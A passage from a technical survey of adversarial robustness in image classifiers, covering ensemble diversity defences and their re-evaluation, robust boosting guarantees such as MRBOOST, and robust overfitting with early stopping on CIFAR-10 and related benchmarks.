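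Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, work with the members' predictions instead. They want all members to agree on the true label but to disagree about which wrong label comes next, so that an attacker cannot push them all towards the same mistake. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

Σ_k L_k − α H(p̄) − β log V.

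Here L_k is member k's cross-entropy loss, and H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is larger when they are more spread out. The constants α and β weight the two added terms. The diversity V is the squared volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-label probabilities, after each vector is scaled to length 1.

With two members, V is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose both members give cat a probability of 0.7. If one gives dog 0.2 and ship 0.1, and the other gives dog 0.1 and ship 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and V is 0.36. If one instead gives the remaining 0.3 entirely to dog and the other gives it entirely to ship, V is 1, its maximum.

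The entropy term is necessary because V depends only on the directions of the vectors. Pang and colleagues prove that without this term, the loss is lowest when every member gives the true label a probability of 1, which leaves no probability on the wrong labels to diversify. With the term included, the ideal solution for three members and ten labels assigns each member three of the nine wrong labels, with no overlap.

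Two later methods act more directly on how attacks spread:

- **DVERGE** (2020) trains each member to resist the other members' weaknesses. It concentrates on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a label but that a tiny change can alter.
- **TRS** (2021) penalises aligned gradients, as GAL does, and also penalises large gradients to make the loss smoother. *LOTOS* (2024) explains that misaligned gradients are not enough by themselves and that the gradients must also change slowly from one input to the next.

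Smoothness can also reduce diversity, however. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies a different kind of smoothness, a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change with its input. A tighter limit made each member more robust but also made the members more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often and the ensemble as a whole became less robust. The LOTOS method counters this by making corresponding layers of different members respond to different directions in their inputs. It made attacks transfer less often and improved robustness against attackers who could not inspect the ensemble.

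### The early results and their re-evaluation

Pang and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of three ResNet-20 networks. ADP raised the ensemble's accuracy under PGD attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation bound of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 93.2% to 93.4%, although each member became less accurate. Training took about 10% longer than usual.

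The attack took ten small steps. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it had stopped too early, and strengthened it one change at a time. The bound stayed at 0.01, less than a third of the usual one:

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| As first published, 10 steps | 48.4 |
| Step size tripled | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs per picture | 7 |
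| A second attack added, which follows the boundary between right and wrong labels | 5 |
| Second attack repeated on the surviving pictures | 0 |

The members' disagreement about wrong labels slowed the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. ADP's loss rewards diversity at the training images but does not require the members to stay diverse throughout U(x).

Tramèr and colleagues had similar success against the ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each member learns to divide the classes into two groups, with a different division for every member, and the ensemble picks the class whose pattern of groups best matches the members' outputs. Giving the members different tasks was meant to prevent adversarial examples from transferring between them. The published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 0.031 was 57%, and the new attack reduced it to under 5%. Tramèr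 and colleagues had to remove some numerically unstable steps to get useful gradients for the attack.

Kariyappa and Qureshi made no comparable claim about GAL. They tested it only against transferred attacks, for which the attacker trained a separate ensemble of five networks with the same architecture. Their results are therefore not evidence that GAL could resist an attacker with access to its gradients.

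### Adversarial training with and without diversity

Kariyappa and Qureshi also compared GAL with ensemble adversarial training. Despite its name, this method trains one model on adversarial examples made for other models. The "ensemble" is the set of models used to generate the attacks, which need not be part of the final classifier. Later papers often use the same name for adversarial training of all the members of an ensemble.

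On CIFAR-10, with ensembles of five small convolutional networks, a transferred version of PGD with momentum (which averages gradients over successive steps) gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered | Bound 0.03 | Bound 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| GAL | 82.4 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9 | 59.9 | 38.6 |
| Both | 80.5 | 66.9 | 55.4 |

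GAL alone helped at the smaller bound and had almost no effect at the larger one. Training on adversarial examples helped far more at both. Adding misaligned gradients to that training gained another 7 and 17 points, so diversity did contribute to robustness against transferred attacks.

Methods since then have mostly combined the two ideas, with an emphasis on adversarial training. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, observe that diversity can leave individual members very weak on some inputs, and that the other members may not be able to outvote them. Their method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), makes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and distributes the hardest among the members by a probabilistic rule. It also adds a term to correct the worst member's most serious mistakes. iGAT improved the performance of four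 existing ensemble methods by up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under attacks with and without access to the ensemble.

Deng and Mu also offer a theorem on why ensembles help. Robust training flattens the loss, which makes it harder to separate two similar images with different labels. They prove that the average of two networks has a lower expected error on such pairs than one network. The theorem requires, among other things, that each network often labels one image of the pair correctly with high confidence and wrongly gives the other the same label with lower confidence. It concerns unperturbed images, with no maximum over U(x), so it explains a gain in ordinary accuracy on hard examples but does not bound robust error.

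Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, abandon the aim of making members differ. Their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), concentrates each member's training on examples where the other members disagree, because that member's vote may decide the outcome. With members a, b and c, the loss for a on an attacked picture z contains the term

e^{μ |p_b − p_c|} · |f_a(z) − f_a(x)|²,

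where p_b and p_c are the probabilities that b and c give the true label at z, and f_a is a's list of probabilities. The squared distance penalises a for changing its prediction under attack. With μ = 5, the weight is 1 if b and c agree exactly and about 55 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A similar term pulls a's prediction on the unaltered picture towards the true label. The attacks used in training target the average of all the members.

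Li and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with adversarial training and compared them on CIFAR-10, using ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks and a bound of 0.031. LAFED and FASTEN are two other recent methods. LAFED makes the members' internal representations differ, while FASTEN aims mainly at fast training. The last column shows what happened when they added CEAT's extra terms to each method:

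| Method | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with CEAT's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19 | 45.98 | 36.05 | 42.97 |
| GAL | 79.64 | 42.56 | 34.70 | 44.15 |
| TRS | 80.38 | 45.74 | 39.06 | 45.74 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 | 48.72 | 44.27 | 47.26 |
| LAFED | 86.94 | 49.24 | 46.04 | 48.40 |
| FASTEN | 81.21 | 51.44 | 47.71 | 48.57 |
| CEAT | 85.74 | 59.25 | 51.75 | – |

With adversarially trained members, none of these ensembles collapses as the original ADP ensemble did. But ADP, GAL and TRS all fall below the 44.04% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' single network reaches under AutoAttack, and DVERGE only matches it. Their network is larger than a ResNet-20, so the comparison does not hold computation equal, but it does show that the early diversity terms achieve little by themselves.

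CEAT's lead needs a closer look, because Li and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time. The figures are again percentages:

| Terms added to adversarial training | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| Distance between predictions on attacked and unaltered pictures | 83.11 | 59.74 |
| The same, weighted by the other members' disagreement | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| Distance terms for attacked and unaltered pictures, unweighted | 85.32 | 58.43 |
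| The same, weighted (full CEAT) | 85.74 | 59.25 |

Adversarial training against the whole ensemble alone reaches 56.36%, which is 4.9 points above FASTEN, the best of the earlier methods, and 10.4 points above ADP. The full method adds another 2.9 points. Only 0.7 to 0.8 of those points come from its collaborative part, the weighting by disagreement, and that gain is not much larger than the sampling error for 10,000 test images.

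Differences in training probably explain part of the gap between the plain version and the earlier methods. ADP, GAL and TRS use a single optimiser for all the members, while CEAT gives each member its own. DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN also use separate optimisers, but they attack members individually instead of attacking the ensemble. Li and colleagues attribute the earlier methods' weaker results to these two choices. Most of the robustness in this comparison comes from how the members train on adversarial examples, and a small part comes from any rule about how they should differ or cooperate.

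Making the members more varied brought only a modest gain. Li and colleagues raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to about 53% by using three networks of different depths, but using four identical networks raised it to about the same level. Dbouk and Shanbhag's method for separating the members' failures also added little to independent adversarial training.

Giving members different parameters may add little diversity if they all still process the input in the same way. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detectors in self-driving cars, generates several detectors with deliberately dissimilar parameters. It found this insufficient, so it also gave each detector its own transformation of the input and trained it to work with that transformation. This cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with different parameters alone, with some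 loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Input transformations can also mask gradients, so the real gain depends on how well the attacks accounted for the transformations.

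## Boosting to full adversarial accuracy on the training set

Boosting makes ensemble members differ without explicitly rewarding them for it, because each one trains on whatever still fools the earlier ones. For unaltered inputs, boosting has a well-known guarantee. If, under every weighting of the training examples, some classifier in a class does slightly better than guessing, then a weighted vote of classifiers from that class gets every training example right. Similar guarantees hold when an attacker can alter the inputs, but they depend on what "better than guessing" means in that setting.

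### A game between a trainer and an attacker

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues described robust boosting as a zero-sum game. The attacker spreads a total weight of 1 over combinations of a training example (x, y), an altered version z from U(x), and a wrong label y′. The trainer spreads a total weight of 1 over the classifiers in a class F to define a weighted vote. A classifier scores +1 on a combination if it labels z correctly, −1 if it outputs y′, and 0 for any other label. The trainer gains the average score under both sets of weights, and the attacker loses the same amount.

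Once the trainer has chosen, the attacker's best reply is to put all the weight on the worst combination. The average score there is the robust margin of the vote on the sample S:

m = min over (x, y) in S, z in U(x) and y′ ≠ y of [ weight of members that output y at z − weight of members that output y′ at z ].

The robust margin of a single example is the same minimum taken over z and y′ only. Margins lie between −1 and 1, and the vote has 100% adversarial accuracy on S exactly when m is positive. If three equally weighted members each misclassify a different version of one picture, two thirds of the vote is right and one third is wrong on each of those versions, so m = 1/3.

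### When a perfect vote exists

Zhang and colleagues proved that a vote with 100% adversarial accuracy on S exists exactly when F meets a weak-learning condition. There must be some τ > 0 such that, for every choice of weights by the attacker, at least one classifier h in F satisfies

weight on which h outputs y ≥ weight on which h outputs y′ + τ.

With two labels, this means h labels at least a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the weighted pictures correctly. With ten labels, h can be right less than half the time, as long as it outputs the true label more often than the wrong label the attacker named.

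The condition is necessary. If a vote has robust margin τ, its members' average score is at least τ on every combination, and therefore under any weighting of the combinations. For each weighting, at least one member must score at least as high as this average.

The other direction is more surprising, because the condition allows a different classifier for each choice of weights, while a vote has to be fixed before the attacker moves. It follows from the minimax theorem, which implies that neither side in a game like this gains by moving second if both may spread their weight. If the trainer can always score τ after seeing the attacker's weights, some fixed vote also scores at least τ against every attacker. That vote has a robust margin of at least τ, so it is right on every version of every training picture. Zhang and colleagues assume that F and the perturbation set are compact, a technical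 condition that replaces finiteness. For pictures with whole-number colour values, the game is effectively finite and the basic form of the theorem is enough.

Therefore, if some vote is perfect on S, any vote with the largest possible robust margin is too. No other way of choosing the weights can guarantee a perfect vote under a weaker condition, because no choice of weights can give a perfect vote unless one exists.

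The three-member case meets the condition with τ = 1/3. Whatever weights the attacker gives the three versions, at least one has a weight w of at most 1/3. The member that errs on that version scores (1 − w) − w, which is at least 1/3.

### A stronger condition that is easier to check

*A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) had already given a guarantee of this kind under a stronger condition. The attacker puts weights only on pairs of a training image x and a wrong label y′. A classifier scores +1 on a pair if it is correct on every version of x in U(x), and −1 if it outputs y′ on any of them. The condition requires that, for every choice of weights, some classifier has a weighted average score of at least γ > 0.

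The proof treats a member's behaviour over all of U(x) as if it were its output on the unaltered picture, and then applies ordinary boosting. This yields a weighted vote in which, for each picture x with correct label y and each wrong label y′, the members that are right everywhere in U(x) outweigh those that output y′ on at least one version in U(x). At any z in U(x), the support for y is at least the first weight and the support for y′ is at most the second, so the vote is right at every z.

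In the three-member case, every member errs somewhere in U(x), so every member scores −1 and the condition fails, although the vote is perfect. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which the input is a single number that the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1, and each classifier is wrong on one interval of length 0.1. No single classifier is robust, but a vote over twenty of them, with intervals laid end to end, has at most two members wrong at any point, so its robust margin is at least 0.8.

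Abernethy and colleagues' condition gives the attacker fewer weights than Zhang and colleagues' game. For CIFAR-10, the weights cover 450,000 pairs of a picture and a wrong label, whereas the game multiplies this number by the size of the perturbation set. Checking a member still takes nine searches per picture, one for each wrong label. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also offer an even stronger condition that needs only one search per picture, for any mistake. This condition requires that, under every weighting of the training pictures, some member has a robust accuracy of at least (1 + γ)/2, which is more than half.

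### MRBOOST step by step

MRBOOST, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, approximates the vote with the largest robust margin by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Give every combination of example, altered version and wrong label the same weight.
2. Find the classifier in F with the highest average score under the current weights, and add it to the ensemble.
3. Set each combination's weight in proportion to exp(−η × total score of the members so far), where η is a small constant. Combinations that fool many members gain weight.
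4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, output the vote in which all T members have equal weight.

In the three-member case with η = 0.25, the weights develop as follows:

| Round | Weight of z₁ | Weight of z₂ | Weight of z₃ | Member added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A, which errs at z₁ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | B, which errs at z₂ |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | C, which errs at z₃ |
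| After round 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |

All members tie in round 1, so the choice of A is arbitrary, as is the choice of B over C in round 2. Choosing A again in round 2 would have been poor, because A errs on the version that now has the most weight. After three rounds, the vote contains each member once and has the largest possible margin, 1/3.

The weights stay spread over many versions of a picture instead of moving entirely to the worst one. Without this smoothing, the attacker could switch from one version to another and the algorithm might not converge.

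Zhang and colleagues state that, for η up to 1/(2√T), the margin after T rounds falls short of the best possible margin by at most order d log(nK/ε)/√T, where d is the number of colour values, n the number of pictures, K the number of labels and ε the attacker's limit. Their proof has a gap because it treats U(x) as a continuum. A single picture then has zero weight, so the algorithm would never react to an isolated adversarial example.

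This problem disappears when colour values are whole numbers. If N is the number of combinations, the standard analysis of the same weighting rule limits the shortfall to (2 ln N + 1/4)/√T when η = 1/(2√T). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ln N is about 8,700. If the best possible margin were 0.1, the bound would guarantee a perfect vote only after about 30 billion rounds, or 1.7 million with a better choice of η. Real ensembles may need far fewer rounds, but the bound guarantees nothing for an ensemble of five.

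### The version for neural networks

Nobody can carry out steps 2 and 3 exactly for neural networks, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with approximations:

- A smooth loss replaces the score. If g(z) is the network's list of logits and CE is cross-entropy, the loss is CE(g(z), y) + CE(−g(z), y′). The added term is small when y′ has a low logit compared with the other labels. Training averages it over all the wrong labels.
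- One altered version of each picture replaces the weights on all of them. The training program finds it with projected gradient descent against the sum of the members' logits.
- The attack includes the member in training as well as the earlier ones, which makes training more stable.
- Each new member starts from the parameters of the one before it.
- The ensemble averages logits instead of counting votes.

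The program also draws training pictures uniformly, so it never gives extra weight to pictures that are hard for the ensemble. Much of the procedure is adversarial training of one member at a time, with attacks aimed at the whole ensemble. The guarantee for MRBOOST doesn't apply to this procedure.

The smooth loss also helps when training a single network. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a large network, WideResNet-34-10, under AutoAttack from 50.13% to 52.07% and increased training time by less than 5%.

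### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested five rounds with ResNet-18 members at a bound of 8/255. They compared MRBOOST with their own implementation of Abernethy and colleagues' method, which they call RobBoost. Each new member started from its predecessor in both methods, which also improved RobBoost. All figures are percentages, and adversarial accuracy is against 20 steps of PGD:

| Members | MRBOOST, unaltered | MRBOOST, attacked | RobBoost, unaltered | RobBoost, attacked |
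|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.34 | 51.92 | 82.18 | 50.97 |
| 2 | 84.97 | 52.97 | 85.60 | 50.13 |
| 3 | 85.28 | 53.62 | 84.59 | 51.77 |
| 4 | 85.99 | 54.26 | 84.21 | 52.79 |
| 5 | 86.16 | 54.42 | 82.78 | 53.28 |

MRBOOST gained 2.5 points of adversarial accuracy and 4.8 points of ordinary accuracy, with most of the gain in ordinary accuracy coming from the second member. RobBoost gained little ordinary accuracy overall, and its final adversarial accuracy was 1.1 points lower than MRBOOST's. Part of this gap arises because RobBoost trains each new member to lower the loss of the whole ensemble, while MRBOOST lowers the new member's own loss. When both used the whole ensemble's loss, MRBOOST's lead fell to 0.7 points.

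Two larger models trained in one go also did worse. Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly as one model reached 51.73% under attack, and a ResNet-152 with slightly more parameters than the five together reached 52.32%. But a single WideResNet-34-10 was a stronger competitor in Zhang and colleagues' results, reaching 54.12% under the same attack with ordinary adversarial training and 55.40% with the new loss. It needs more computation per image than five ResNet-18 networks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag noted that larger single networks can also match such ensembles at equal computation.

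The comparison also lacks the simplest ensemble, five networks trained independently and averaged. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from boosting rather than averaging.

The attack was also fairly weak. For WideResNet-34-10 with the new loss, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. A similar drop would leave the boosted ensemble at about 51%.

Abernethy and colleagues' own experiments were mainly about training time. An ensemble of five ResNet-32 networks reached 47.4% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 46% for a single ResNet-110, and took less time to train. An ensemble of five smaller ResNet-20 networks reached 45.6%, slightly below the single network. To save memory, they stored the earlier members' scores on each unaltered picture and reused them during training attacks. Only the new member was run on the altered picture,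 so these were not true attacks on the whole ensemble.

All these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The later method BARRE is also a form of boosting, and it matched averaging ensembles trained with MRBOOST. Li and colleagues' CEAT is not a boosting method, but it also places extra emphasis on contested examples. On CIFAR-100, their ensemble of three networks reached 27.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.32% for the best earlier method they tested, but they did not test MRBOOST. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is far more robust than any of these boosted ensembles.

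### Members that are robust on less than half of the data

If each member is robust on only 10% of pictures, a vote may be useless, because the attacker might fool 90% of the members on every picture. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) showed that boosting can still work if members can abstain and the ensemble does not vote.

The members of these ensembles need a stronger kind of robustness, however. The doubled perturbation set of x contains every natural picture that shares at least one altered version with x. At a bound of 8/255, this is every picture within 16/255 of x. A barely robust learner is a training algorithm whose classifiers have a low ordinary error ε′ and, on a fraction β of examples, give the same label throughout the doubled set. It must do this on every distribution for which the true labelling is perfectly robust.

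The method, β-RoBoost, builds a chain of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h₁ with the barely robust learner.
2. Turn h₁ into a classifier that can abstain. Given an input z, it considers every natural picture that the attacker could have altered into z. If h₁ gives all of them the same label, it outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains.
3. Draw new examples, keep those on which the attacker can force every earlier classifier to abstain, and train the next classifier on them. Repeat this for T rounds in total.
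4. For a new input, output the answer of the first classifier in the chain that does not abstain.

The original picture x is always among the candidates in step 2, so the attacker can make the classifier abstain but can't make it give any answer other than h₁(x). If h₁ is constant within 16/255 of x, the attacker can't make the classifier abstain either, because every candidate lies within 8/255 of z and z lies within 8/255 of x.

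Each round covers at least a fraction β of the examples that remain, so at most (1 − β)^T are left after T rounds. Ordinary mistakes add at most ε′ in round 1, (1 − β)ε′ in round 2, and so on, which sums to less than ε′/β. Hence

robust error ≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 0.1, thirty rounds and ε′ = 0.005, the bound is 5% + 4.2%, or 9.2%. Members that are robust on a tenth of the examples can therefore form an ensemble that is robust on more than 90%. This result covers new data only because it assumes that each member's robustness holds on new data.

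Boosting needs the doubled perturbation set when β is at most one half. To show this, Blum and colleagues construct infinitely many pairs of points in which the two points share one altered version. One point in each pair has the label +1 and the other −1, and only one of them occurs in the data. A learner that labels each shared version by tossing a coin makes no mistakes on unaltered points and is robust on half the data on average. But no learner can determine the correct label of the shared version for a pair that has not appeared in training, so boosting can't bring the robust error below one half. When β is above one half, ordinary boosting works with the original perturbation set.

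Current image classifiers are far from meeting these requirements. The adversarially trained ResNet-110 in Abernethy and colleagues' experiments had 28.9% adversarial accuracy at 16/255, which suggests a β of about 0.29 in the first round. For a robust error of 25%, the theorem then requires an ordinary error of at most 3.6%, both at first and on the harder examples that remain. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 mislabels 18% of unaltered pictures, even with a bound of 8/255. Step 2 also needs a proof that h₁ is constant around every input, so the ensemble would have to compute a certificate for each prediction. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the ordinary error has to shrink with β.

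### Robust margins and new data

The guarantees for voting ensembles cover only the training sample. Zhang and colleagues still expect a large robust margin to help on new data, because classifiers with large ordinary margins tend to do well there. They cite earlier work for this but do not prove a bound for their ensembles. Abernethy and colleagues note that one could derive generalisation bounds from the margin or the number of boosting rounds, but they omit them because such bounds are far too loose for deep networks even without an attacker.

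A large robust margin on the sample doesn't by itself guarantee robustness on new data. Suppose F contains a classifier with no robust error on the sample. A vote that gives it all the weight has robust margin 1, the largest possible. But this classifier is an RERM, and a single RERM can fail on new data. Montasser (2023) therefore argues in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that robust learning has to go beyond minimising error on the sample.

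Zhang and colleagues' experiments with single networks give some indirect support for using margins. With ordinary cross-entropy, the adversarial accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.95% at its best point in training to 46.39% at the end, a case of robust overfitting. With the loss designed to enlarge margins, it fell from 51.86% to 48.47%. This loss also reduced the fall on SVHN, from 9.3 points to 6.5, and on CIFAR-100, from 4.1 to 3.3. Most of the fall remained in every case. Zhang and colleagues did not report the networks' robust margins, so the improvement may have another cause.

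## The gap between training and test robustness in practice

Boosting can in principle give a vote 100% adversarial accuracy on its training set, and a single large network can come close to that with plain adversarial training. On new pictures, both may do far worse. The robust generalisation gap of a classifier f measures the difference between a training set S and a test set T:

gap = adversarial accuracy on S − adversarial accuracy on T = R(f; T) − R(f; S).

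*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured the gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on PGD attacks. The network correctly classified almost the whole training set even under attack, but its adversarial accuracy on the test set was only 47%, about 50 points lower.

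Ordinary accuracy fell much less between training and test data. The network labelled about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly. If it labels a picture correctly under every allowed change, it also labels the unaltered picture correctly, so its ordinary accuracy on the training set must have been at least about 97%. The gap in ordinary accuracy was therefore between 10 and 13 points, about a fifth to a quarter of the gap in robust accuracy.

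The gap does not appear on every dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same kind of training gave about 90% adversarial accuracy on the test set, close to the training-set figure. MNIST pictures are almost purely black and white, so a network can undo small changes by pushing each pixel towards black or white, whichever is nearer. When Schmidt and colleagues built such a step into the network, it needed far fewer MNIST pictures to become robust, but the same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

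"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" compares networks trained on subsets of different sizes. Reaching a given test accuracy took many more training images under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than adversarial accuracy did. This fits a theorem in the same paper that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even for two Gaussian clusters.

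### Measuring the gap

Robust accuracy on both training and test data is usually measured with attacks, so both figures are upper bounds on the true values. Their difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap, and a weak attack can make the gap look too small or too large.

Using different attacks on the training and test sets adds a further error. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose final test accuracy was 44.92% under ten steps of PGD and 41.84% under AutoAttack. Using PGD on the training set and AutoAttack on the test set would add 3.1 points to the gap measured with PGD alone. The difference between attacks was much larger for a network trained on SVHN with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction under attack. Its test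 accuracy was 59.50% under PGD and 40.36% under AutoAttack.

Some researchers train on one-step attacks to save time, but the network may then learn to resist only those attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. If the evaluation uses the same one-step attack on the training and test sets, the gap may look small although the network has almost no robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that a stronger attack reveals this failure on the training set itself. A robust generalisation gap, by contrast, appears only on data that the network has not trained on.

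The result also depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, a researcher evaluates. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result, because that score may be high partly by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true adversarial accuracy of 50%, and we measure each on 10,000 test pictures. The standard error is 0.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 50.8%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes the real bias smaller.

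The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using a validation set held out from the training data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. Its adversarial accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, but much of that error affects all the checkpoints alike, so it hardly changes their ranking.

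### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, more passes through the data rarely do harm, and researchers often train for as long as they can. But Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, after a certain point, adversarial accuracy falls on the test set while it still rises on the training set. They called this robust overfitting.

Their standard CIFAR-10 run lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. The training attack takes ten PGD steps within 8/255. A wide residual network's adversarial accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

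The same thing happened on other datasets and under l2 changes. All accuracies below are percentages on test data, and the final adversarial accuracy is an average over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Bound | Adversarial, best checkpoint | Adversarial, end | Ordinary, best checkpoint | Ordinary, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
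| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The ImageNet result is less clear than the rest. Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust network, and its adversarial accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points, so unstable training may account for part of the decline in adversarial accuracy.

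In most of the other rows, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while adversarial accuracy fell. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, subtracting ordinary error from robust error gives the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly when they are attacked. This share rose from 29.3% at the best checkpoint to 38.0% at the end of training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern in individual pictures. Those that lost their robustness after the best checkpoint were generally still labelled correctly when unaltered.

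Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, which trained for only 100 epochs, also followed this pattern. Adversarial accuracy fell most on SVHN, from 52.09% at the best checkpoint to 42.76% at the last. Ordinary accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The effect also appears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.74% to 41.84%.

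Robust overfitting can occur without a sudden drop in the learning rate, although the decline on CIFAR-10 starts just after one. Rice and colleagues tried four other schedules, including a gradual linear decrease and one in which the rate rises and then falls, and robust overfitting occurred with all of them. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but their best checkpoints were worse than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate of 0.01, the decline began before any drop. This suggests that the cause is long training at a low rate.

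Small adjustments to the schedule made little difference. Lowering the post-drop learning rate from 0.01 to 0.006 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18's best checkpoint from 53.3% to 54.0%, but accuracy still declined afterwards. With one-step training, a 50-epoch schedule ended at about the same accuracy as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Such a short schedule is effectively early stopping, and it works only if the number of epochs is chosen well.

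Larger networks also have this problem, although they are more robust overall. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its best adversarial accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final adversarial accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. As width increases, the final test error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in ordinary training. Larger size and longer training both let a network fit its training data more closely, but only larger size improved accuracy on attacked test data.

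### What early stopping achieves

Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data instead of the last one, changed the ranking of methods. Rice and colleagues found that the 56.6% adversarial accuracy published for TRADES on CIFAR-10 depended on stopping soon after the learning rate dropped. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy was 49.4%. With the published figure, TRADES had seemed a clear advance over plain adversarial training when it appeared in 2019.

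Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% accuracy under the same 20-step attack and with the same architecture as the published TRADES result. Both results come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, so both are slightly inflated, but the comparison is fair. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can misstate the difference between them by eight percentage points, more than most new methods claim to gain.

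No other single remedy clearly beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried two penalties on large parameters and two ways of modifying the training images, each with its best setting. When trained to the end, the best of these reached 51.2% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18, against 53.1% for early stopping. Even at its best checkpoint, none beat the best checkpoint of plain training by more than 0.4 points. The one clear improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, and this also needed early stopping. With these images, robust test accuracy varied by almost 10 points between epochs, with a best of 59.8% and a final average of 52.9%.

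Early stopping narrows the gap from both sides, because the most robust checkpoint has a lower robust error on the test set than the last one and always had a higher robust error on the training set. However, most of the vulnerable pictures remain vulnerable. Even the best checkpoint of the standard CIFAR-10 run fails on 43% of test pictures under attack.

### Memorised examples and wrong labels

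Researchers still do not agree on what causes robust overfitting, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalisation as a persistent challenge. Some explanations concern the labels.

Training normally asks a network to give the true label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Dong and colleagues argue that this target doesn't suit some altered pictures. If a picture of a cat already looks rather like a dog, the worst altered version within 8/255 may deserve only modest confidence. The network fits the easier pictures first, then memorises the hard ones with their overconfident targets, and its robustness on new pictures declines.

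"Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training" shows that networks have enough capacity to memorise adversarial training examples without generalising at all. When all the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with random ones, plain adversarial training failed to fit the data, but TRADES still reached almost 100% adversarial accuracy on the training set. Test accuracy can only be about 10% in this setting, because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new pictures.

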